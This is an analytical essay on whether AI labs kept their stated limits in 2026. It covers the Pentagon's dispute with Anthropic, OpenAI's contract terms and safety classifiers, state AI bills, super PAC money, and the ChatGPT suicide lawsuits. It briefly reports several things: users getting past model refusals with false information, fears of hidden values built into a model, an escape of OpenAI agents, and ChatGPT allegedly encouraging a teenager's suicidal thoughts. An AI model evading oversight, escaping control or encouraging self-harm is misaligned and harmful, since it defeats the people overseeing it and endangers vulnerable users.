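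Claude tended to use the tool just before taking consequential actions, often noting that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision-making, they found markedly lower rates of misaligned behaviour on several internal evaluations. They hadn't yet separated the effect of the reminder from the effect of pausing to reflect. They could do this by comparing Claude's behaviour after an ethical reminder with its behaviour after an equally long pause and an irrelevant message.

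The experiment suggests that Anthropic listened to at least some of its visitors and tested one of their ideas. But the idea was a suggestion for improving Claude, and the company doesn't describe it as a response to criticism or say in its post that the tool became part of a released product. The Catholic Herald reported that Olah also expressed interest in how imitating the Catholic sacrament of confession might affect a model's understanding of itself, which is even further from a change in the product.

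Claude's constitution is another possible case. Anthropic asked people from different fields and traditions for feedback while writing it, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that religious and ethics leaders had helped. Anthropic's post on the meetings doesn't identify any passages it changed in response to feedback. Outsiders could judge how much influence those leaders had if Anthropic published the comments it received and marked the resulting changes.

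No evidence has come to light that a frontier lab delayed a release, withdrew a product, changed a policy or accepted outside oversight because of religious criticism. This doesn't prove that the criticism had no effect. Companies seldom explain their internal decisions, participants can't discuss everything they heard, and an encyclical might influence engineers or legislators over many years. But other critics have got results much faster. OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract within three days, while users were deleting its app and employees were protesting. Churches have a large audience, but their disapproval hasn't yet caused a lab noticeable losses.

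Some of the things religious leaders have asked for are also much harder for the labs to accept than others. Anthropic was willing to take advice about how to give Claude a good character, which probably also makes the model more useful to customers. Leo's demands about who controls AI and how quickly companies develop it would require the labs to give up far more, and he didn't make Olah's invitation conditional on any of them. By June 3, nine days after the launch, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, following a funding round that valued it at $965 billion.

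## Government coercion and whether stated limits held

The US government asked Anthropic to give up limits and, unlike the religious leaders who asked the labs to accept limits, could do the company serious harm if it refused. The Pentagon dispute therefore tested whether Anthropic's red lines would hold. It also tested OpenAI, which claimed the same limits and then signed with the Pentagon.

### What Anthropic would and wouldn't do

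Anthropic willingly supplied the military before the dispute. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the company's two lawsuits, traced the relationship in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon later received Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The government gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. The company's military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

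Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defended the two exclusions on different grounds. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He argued that the government already buys personal records without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life before the law caught up.

He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, mainly because today's models aren't reliable enough. He thought such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence and had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. Anthropic could therefore drop this limit later without contradicting itself, if models improved and the military had proper safeguards.

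Anthropic may also have been willing to compromise. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had discussed exceptions at a meeting in December 2025. By his account, officials would have had to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. Lin interpreted this as an offer to allow exceptions. If Michael's account is correct, that limit was negotiable in an emergency. The arrangement would also have given Anthropic a say in live operations, which helps explain why officials disliked it.

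### How the talks broke down

In autumn 2025, during discussions about a new use of Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of the company's own restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. On January 9, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Amodei and Michael exchanged draft language by email from December to early March, and Lin found the private negotiations consistently respectful.

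Hegseth was fairly complimentary too when he met Amodei on February 24, praising Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and calling the company's concerns "understandable", according to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the government didn't dispute. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to concede or face the penalties he had threatened. Amodei replied in his public statement that the threats contradicted each other, because labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk would treat it as a danger to national security, while invoking the Defense Production Act would treat Claude as essential to it.

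By then the two sides were arguing over wording. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's latest compromise came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* gives an example from a memo Amodei sent to staff, which The Information later published. Amodei wrote that officials had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if it deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", which he said was the one line that exactly matched what the company feared most.

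Only Amodei's side of that exchange is public. If his account is accurate, the exchange weakens the Pentagon's assurance that it had no interest in mass surveillance. But officials could have had a more innocent reason, such as wanting to analyse bulk data about foreigners without a dispute over each dataset.

Amodei refused on February 26 and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

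Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, using two laws. On March 4, the day the company received his letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic held to its limits in the negotiations, but it couldn't tell whether the Pentagon followed them in practice. Lin found that the company had no technical way to enforce its terms and couldn't see what officials asked Claude to do. The Decoder reported in early March that the military was using Claude extensively in the war with Iran, through a Palantir system called Maven.

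### OpenAI's deal

In the February 26 note in which he endorsed Anthropic's limits, Altman also told staff that he wanted a deal to put OpenAI's models on classified systems, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* by Axios, which obtained the note. He wrote that he wanted to do the right thing, "not the easy thing that looks strong but is disingenuous".

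The Pentagon had told both OpenAI and Google that they would have to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Elon Musk's xAI had recently agreed to that condition, but its model, Grok, wasn't seen as a full replacement for Claude, so the Pentagon still had a reason to want OpenAI or Google.

Employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their executives to resist the Pentagon's pressure, with 796 signatures from Google and 98 from OpenAI. Google is a much larger company, so the totals don't show whose staff cared more. The employees' attempt to solve the labs' collective action problem failed within a day. If both companies had held out, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to replace Claude.

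OpenAI signed its agreement on February 27, hours after Trump's order. It published several clauses the next day and added others on March 2, after users and employees objected. The table compares Anthropic's position with OpenAI's amended terms.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Military uses outside the two exclusions | "All lawful purposes", subject to the clauses below |
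| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human |
| Defence intelligence agencies | May use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence | Need a separate agreement |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, cloud-based safety controls and cleared staff |

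The published ban in OpenAI's weapons clause would no longer apply if the law or the Pentagon's policy stopped requiring human control. Amodei wrote in his memo that Hegseth could change the policy by himself. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. But the published extract gives a date for only one Pentagon policy, a 2023 directive, and cites it for testing requirements. The unpublished text may settle whether later changes could loosen the ban.

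The original surveillance clause had a similar weakness. It forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with existing law, but existing law lets agencies buy a great deal of that information, which was Amodei's complaint. The amendment closed much of this gap by naming commercially acquired data, so Altman's stated limit on surveillance was better protected on Monday than when he signed on Friday.

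The remaining difficulty is that the amended clauses depend on intent. They forbid "deliberate" tracking and say the system won't be "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance. Lawyers and employees worried that officials might still collect information on Americans incidentally, The Decoder reported, citing the Financial Times. For example, analysts searching a large dataset for a foreign suspect could build profiles of thousands of Americans along the way. Whether that counted as deliberate could depend on an official's own account of the search.

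Oddly, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's clause about purchased data days after it had reportedly asked Anthropic to delete one about bulk data. Perhaps the word "deliberate" made OpenAI's clause loose enough for officials to accept. They may also have cared less about the wording than about which company had challenged them in public, as Lin's ruling suggests.

OpenAI said it wanted to calm the conflict. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be labelled a supply chain risk. Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's US national security policy lead, said in March that the company was working to have the label removed. OpenAI deserves some credit for opposing the label, because it was driving government customers from Anthropic to OpenAI. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to oppose it, since a future administration could do the same to any supplier.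 The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include OpenAI, Amazon and Nvidia, also raised concerns with the Pentagon.

### Clauses and technical controls

OpenAI argues that its deal protects the red lines better than Anthropic's contract did because it doesn't rely on clauses alone. The models run only in the cloud, under safety controls that OpenAI chooses. These include classifiers, programs designed to detect forbidden uses, which OpenAI can update. Engineers and researchers with security clearances follow the work. OpenAI says these measures will let it check for itself whether the Pentagon crosses a red line.

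Anthropic had nothing comparable on the Pentagon's systems. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but Lin found that Anthropic couldn't see the scores and that the tool couldn't intervene. OpenAI has a good argument here, because a company can't object to a breach it can't see, however strict its contract.

In his memo, Amodei argued against relying on such controls, which he estimated were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. A model can't determine whether a human will approve a strike, whether the data it is given describes Americans, or whether people consented to the use of their data. A user can often get past its refusals by giving it false information about the data.

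His argument is strongest on surveillance, because a table of phone locations looks much the same no matter who collected it or how. It is weaker against the rule that models stay in the cloud, because that rule works regardless of what information the model has. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, which is plausible for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its connection. But a weapon that stayed connected could take targets from a remote model, so OpenAI would have to rely on its clause, classifiers or staff to prevent that.

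OpenAI also spoke confidently about its limits before it had settled the details. On February 28 it wrote that under its deal with the Pentagon, the Pentagon couldn't use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The following Wednesday, LaRossa said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", and the two sides had three months to work them out.

Pentagon officials said Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but Lin found that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safety controls and can update them while the military is using the system. If officials were mainly worried about a supplier's technical ability to interfere, OpenAI should have worried them more.

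### The leaked memo

Amodei sent the "safety theater" memo to more than 2,000 employees on February 27, and The Information published it on March 4. In it, he accused Altman of backing Anthropic in public while making it easier for the government to punish the company. He wrote that the administration was hostile partly because Anthropic hadn't donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", and because it had supported AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife reportedly gave $25 million to a pro-Trump fundraising committee.

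Amodei took the same position on surveillance and autonomous weapons in his private memo as he did in public, which counts in his favour. His tone about the government was very different. In his public statement of February 26, he stressed Anthropic's wish to keep serving the military, while in the memo he accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of telling "straight up lies". On March 3, four days after he sent the memo and a day before it leaked, he told a Morgan Stanley event that Anthropic and the Pentagon had "much more in common than we have differences".

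He could have believed all of this, since people can distrust officials yet want to supply an army. But he was still trying to win a contract, and investors who heard only the Morgan Stanley speech would have misjudged how bad relations were.

The memo also gives some support to the strategic view. Amodei told his staff that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes" and that his main concern was whether OpenAI's employees would believe Altman's account. He was thinking about reputation, and perhaps recruitment, almost as soon as the talks collapsed. This doesn't show that he refused the Pentagon's terms for those reasons, since a sincere chief executive whose company had just lost its largest government customers would probably also want to know who supported him.

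### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two laws, and a different court reviews decisions under each, so Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called her decision "a disgrace".

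On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her case involved a law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. Congress passed the law out of concern about foreign attacks. Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition and that the government had punished it for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond before acting.

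Lin relied heavily on the order of events. Officials had recorded no supply chain concerns about Anthropic in years of working with it. Michael completed a four-page memo justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered it. Within two days of signing the memo, he told Amodei that a deal was close. Agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The government first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that the company might tamper with a future version.

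The Pentagon's best argument is about future versions. Government lawyers said AI models are too large and opaque for the military to inspect the way it inspects hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They feared that Anthropic might secretly build its moral judgments into a model before delivering it. Anthropic does train Claude to follow a written constitution, so it is reasonable to wonder how those values might affect a military task.

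But other labs train values into their models too, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it. Those tests might miss hidden behaviour, which would give officials a sound reason to choose a supplier they trusted more, but wouldn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should stop using Claude in its accounts department.

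Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sided with the Pentagon and argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. On that view, Anthropic's mistake was trying to keep the Pentagon as a customer while keeping its limits on military use.

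The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, voting two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government supply chains. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

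He and Judge Neomi Rao had hinted at this at a hearing in May, when they suggested that unpredictable technology and a lack of trust in its maker could be reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had criticised Hegseth's decision at that hearing, dissented.

The different laws explain only part of the disagreement. Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals court majority thought it was managing a military risk. If the majority is right, the government acted against Anthropic because of its contract terms. If Lin is right, Anthropic might have avoided much of the punishment by holding the same position without publicizing it, and that would discourage labs from telling the public what they refuse to do.

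On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and supply chain, while Lin's ruling stops the government from banning it elsewhere.

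The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists appeals court briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former military leaders and technology trade groups. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed one in their personal capacities. A group of Catholic theologians and ethicists also filed one, which gives some support to the suspicion that Anthropic's religious outreach might win it political allies. But the docket doesn't show that anyone in the group had attended Anthropic's meetings, and Catholics had their own reasons to oppose autonomous weapons.

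### What the refusal cost

Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The evidence before Lin showed smaller losses by the time of her injunction in March. These included a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract, which switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers had also contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. Anthropic feared that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions" of its total 2026 revenue. The injunction limited the damage.

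The gains are easier to see. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, and by early March Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $19 billion, up from $14 billion a few weeks before. But about 80% of that revenue came from businesses, so a surge in consumer downloads could directly affect only a small part of it, and the dispute may have had little to do with the rest of the growth.

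Anthropic's sincerity should be judged by the cost it expected on February 26, two days after Hegseth threatened to cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency. If Amodei thought a full ban would cost $3 billion and had a one-in-four chance of surviving in court, the expected loss would be $750 million, almost four times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract. Even if he hoped for good publicity, he could hardly have expected App Store revenue to cover that loss.

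Anthropic's first refusal is therefore reasonably good evidence that it meant what it said. Its persistence afterwards is weaker evidence, because by then backing down would also have hurt the company. Some investors were frustrated with Amodei, and one person told Reuters, in remarks The Decoder repeated, that the company had "an ego and diplomacy problem". But according to the same report, he could no longer give in without alienating employees and customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stand. His promise had tied his hands, as CSET's account of costly signals predicts, so a less sincere chief executive might have held out as well.

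OpenAI and xAI may have meant what they said even though they signed. A lab might share a red line and think it can protect it better by taking the contract. OpenAI gave detailed reasons for thinking so, and the Pentagon would have found another supplier if OpenAI had refused. Yet OpenAI gave up very little. It gained a classified contract, and several agencies, including the State Department, switched from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's. Its best claim to have acted on its stated limits is the amendment, which it made only after losing users and goodwill over the first version.

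### The government's orders in June

The government also restricted what labs could release. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to the same analysis, the result was a licensing system in practice, although the administration had described its approach as voluntary.

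These episodes are weaker evidence of the companies' values than the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic was obeying a legal order, as a company with no moral views would probably have done. OpenAI formally had more choice, but it had seen what happened to a supplier that refused the government, so its cooperation could have come from caution, agreement or fear. Neither company had to permit a use it had promised to forbid.

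The withdrawals weaken the labs' claim that competition prevents anyone from holding a model back. That same month, Amodei was proposing a law that would let the government block dangerous releases after independent testing. Officials had already found a way to take a model off the market without such a law, and without having to publish the kind of test results his plan would have relied on.

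## Lobbying and litigation compared with public statements

When lawmakers draft a bill, a company that says it wants regulation has to decide which duties it will accept. Its letters to the lawmakers are therefore better evidence of its views than its speeches, even though it knows the letters will probably become public.

### California's first attempt

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut a model down. The state attorney general could have sued violators. Leaders of some of the companies it covered had already asked for regulation. Altman had urged the US Senate in May 2023 to create an agency that would license powerful models, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had written in 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate.

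OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21. Jason Kwon wrote that the company supported the goal of safe development, but that federal agencies should handle national security risks such as biological weapons. He also warned that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right, because Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the safety plans but not to the plans themselves.

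A company can oppose one bill and still want regulation, but OpenAI's preference for federal rules in this period looks more like a preference for voluntary ones. Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One backed the US AI Safety Institute, which worked with labs voluntarily, and the others dealt with research computing and AI education. None would have required OpenAI to test a model or hold one back. In March 2025, the company asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

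Meta executive Rob Sherman told Wiener that the company shared his goals but that the bill put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta released models for anyone to download, so it would have had a harder time than its rivals controlling how people used them. Local News Matters quoted Google's claim that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Google's official position was to oppose the bill unless lawmakers amended it, according to a committee analysis cited in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

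The bill also protected employees who reported dangers. The Markup (2024) reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about this in their long letters, and Kwon didn't mention it either. Protecting whistleblowers doesn't require a settled science of AI testing, so a company that objected only to premature technical standards could have endorsed that part of the bill.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *California AI Legislation*, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener dropped the new state division for frontier models, a duty on cloud companies to check their customers, and penalties for violations that caused no harm or imminent risk. Wiener accepted many of its suggestions. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. Amodei later told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" because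 precise testing rules would quickly become outdated. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Anthropic did more than its rivals to make SB 1047 acceptable, but it also weakened the bill and never gave it an unqualified endorsement.

### Europe's code and California's second bill

Altman toured world capitals in 2023 calling for AI regulation. That June, TIME reported that OpenAI had privately argued to EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk. A high-risk label would have brought stricter duties under the EU's planned AI Act. The Act became law in 2024, and a voluntary code of practice now gives developers of general-purpose models one way to comply with it. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI also lobbied to weaken the code before committing to it.

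Anthropic and Google also agreed to sign the code, though Google warned that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, but its refusal was consistent with its public criticism of the code.

OpenAI soon tried to use the code in California, where Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. It would make the largest developers publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. In a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state requirements once it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He didn't name SB 53. He also asked the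 state to exempt smaller developers, which doesn't fit the usual accusation of regulatory capture.

The labs' testing agreements with the federal government were voluntary. Under Lehane's proposal, a company could have satisfied a binding state law by signing one, and its employees might have lost the whistleblower protections.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It preferred federal rules but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic, 2025). Its support was timely because trade groups including Chamber of Progress were lobbying against the bill, as OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53* reported. Google helps fund Chamber of Progress. A company that funds a trade group can influence a bill without arguing publicly under its own name, so its own letters may understate its opposition.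 Anthropic gave up fairly little by endorsing the bill, though, since it already published a safety policy.

A year later, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. Alex Goryachev (2026), on his own site, says OpenAI opposed the bill before it passed. Kwon said in October 2025 that the company hadn't opposed the bill and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. Kwon's account matches the letter more closely than the other two, but it omits how much of the law would have become optional under that harmonisation.

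By August 2026 OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) connected the request to the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer. According to Goryachev, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation as well as after release. Lehane also wanted companies to promptly notify any organisation whose security their models breached.

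These duties would apply to OpenAI, and asking for them drew attention to an embarrassing failure. But OpenAI had already expanded its own monitoring by then, so rivals that hadn't would have had more work to do. The request is consistent both with alarm at the failure and with an attempt to raise competitors' costs.

### The New York law

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill than SB 53. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Jack Clark of Anthropic said at the time that the company hadn't taken a position and worried about the effect on smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors replied that he had written it to exclude them.

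Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the result. Lehane now lists the act among the laws that OpenAI has supported. This is accurate for the final version, but OpenAI gave its support after the strictest provisions had been removed and Hochul was ready to sign.

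Lehane endorsed four more California bills in September 2026, again after the legislature had passed them. His support could still have helped prevent a veto. One would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards, to reduce the risk of biological weapons. In 2024 Kwon argued that federal agencies should manage such risks. Because the new bill relies on federal standards, the change is smaller than it looks, but OpenAI did accept a role for state enforcement that it had earlier resisted. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI hadn't endorsed some of the four bills before and said that a recent jump in AI capabilities had made it reconsider.

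### What the companies asked of Congress in 2026

Lehane also called for mandatory national rules, including common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. He wanted them to apply only to the few well-resourced labs with the most capable models, and he said Congress should act before it adjourned. This was a substantial change from the voluntary partnership that OpenAI had proposed 18 months earlier. He named four California bills but none in Congress. He wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", which leaves the company free to decide later whether a particular bill meets that standard.

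Anthropic (2026) asked for much the same checks and power to block releases that Amodei had proposed in June, backed by civil penalties. The company calls this "the strongest policy proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker to date". In 2024 it asked Wiener to remove most penalties for violations that hadn't yet caused harm. Anthropic, like OpenAI, says it changed its position because AI models are becoming more powerful.

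That explanation is plausible, because 2026 models could find thousands of serious software flaws and 2024 models could not. It would be more convincing if either company had said in 2024 what level of capability would change its position. Anthropic also asks for tighter chip export controls and for action against rivals that train on the outputs of American models. Both measures would protect its business as well as national security.

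In March 2025, Google asked the White House to support a federal law that would override state rules for frontier models. A company can reasonably want a single set of rules, but if Congress overrides the states before agreeing on its own standards, developers may face fewer duties than before. Anthropic could more credibly claim to be pursuing regulation in 2025, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate rejected the ban that July.

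### Political money

Companies and their executives also spent money to help elect sympathetic legislators, much of it through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

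Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future favours light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The table lists some of the main contributions to these and other networks.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists | Leading the Future | $50 million | Reports differ on whether they or their firm paid |
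| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife | Leading the Future | $25 million | Their own |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, a nonprofit | $40 million | The company's, with a ban on election use |
| Dario Amodei | Public First's super PAC network | $1 million | His own |
| Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder | Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC | $250,000 | His own |
| OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance, a rival to Leading the Future | More than $200,000 promised | Their own |
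| Meta | Its own super PACs, for state elections | $65 million planned | The company's |

The New York Times reported Meta's plan in February 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported Amodei's gift in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, and Shultz (2026) reported Brown's in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*. Shultz links Brown's gifts to Anthropic's efforts to win over the Trump administration. Brown also gave $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Blackburn had fought the ban on state AI laws, so his reasons may have included AI policy. Amodei had complained in his leaked February memo that Anthropic was out of favour partly because it hadn't donated to Trump.

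OpenAI states in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it has given no company money to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. In February, Lehane told CNN the reason was that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending, according to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*. News coverage sometimes fails to distinguish OpenAI from its president. For instance, the summary of Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes super PACs "backed by OpenAI".

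OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest funders of Leading the Future, which spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. OpenAI says it has supported the act. Brockman said in May that he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

OpenAI staff objected to Greg Brockman's gift to Leading the Future, which they saw as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute, drawing on internal Slack messages. On June 1, Kwon showed employees a preview of OpenAI's statement that no outside group spoke for the company. Ten days later, Brockman told staff that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more, according to a message obtained by The New York Times and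 quoted in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future had been expecting a second $25 million from Brockman and his wife. Brockman didn't announce his decision publicly, so he seems to have made it more to satisfy his staff than to improve OpenAI's image.

Reuters reported in February that Anthropic would spend $20 million backing candidates who supported AI regulation. But Anthropic had barred the use of this gift in federal elections, as it later confirmed in Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. It gave another $20 million in July and publicly stated that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election.

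The restriction is less strict in practice than it sounds. Public First Action has ties to three super PACs (Axios, 2026). *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026) reported that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. If the group had planned to spend $20 million from other donors on public education, Anthropic's gift could pay for that work and free the other money for elections without breaking the restriction. Nobody outside the group can tell how much money, if any, it shifted this way.

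Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, more than Leading the Future spent on the race. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores thought the spending had made AI a more prominent issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Both networks became more cautious afterwards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in November. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, so the results can't show which side's policies voters preferred. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, also thought it was unclear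 how much AI had affected the congressional results.

OpenAI's June statement urged groups that campaign on AI to be honest about whom they represent. Bot Mutiny reported that Leading the Future had put more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the super PACs denied wrongdoing, and that Public First had also faced criticism for disclosing too little about its donors.

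### The ChatGPT suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The same day, OpenAI published a post on helping people in crisis. The company admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and said it would introduce parental controls.

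The controls arrived on September 29, about five weeks after the suit and more than five months after Adam's death. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to teenagers. The timing suggests that the suit and its publicity sped up the work, though OpenAI may have started before the family sued.

On October 14 Altman wrote that OpenAI had managed to mitigate "the serious mental health issues" and would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions. Two weeks later the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. A faulty safeguard could affect that many people in distress, though the figure doesn't measure harm done by ChatGPT.

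OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November. It denied causing Adam's death and attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. It said its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that federal law protected the company from the claims. In an accompanying post, OpenAI promised to make its case respectfully.

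OpenAI has a fair point that a defendant must defend itself. In California, a defendant risks losing any defence it leaves out of its answer, so lawyers list every one that might apply. The company is also entitled to present the parts of the conversations that the family left out. OpenAI can do both without believing that the teenager who died was to blame.

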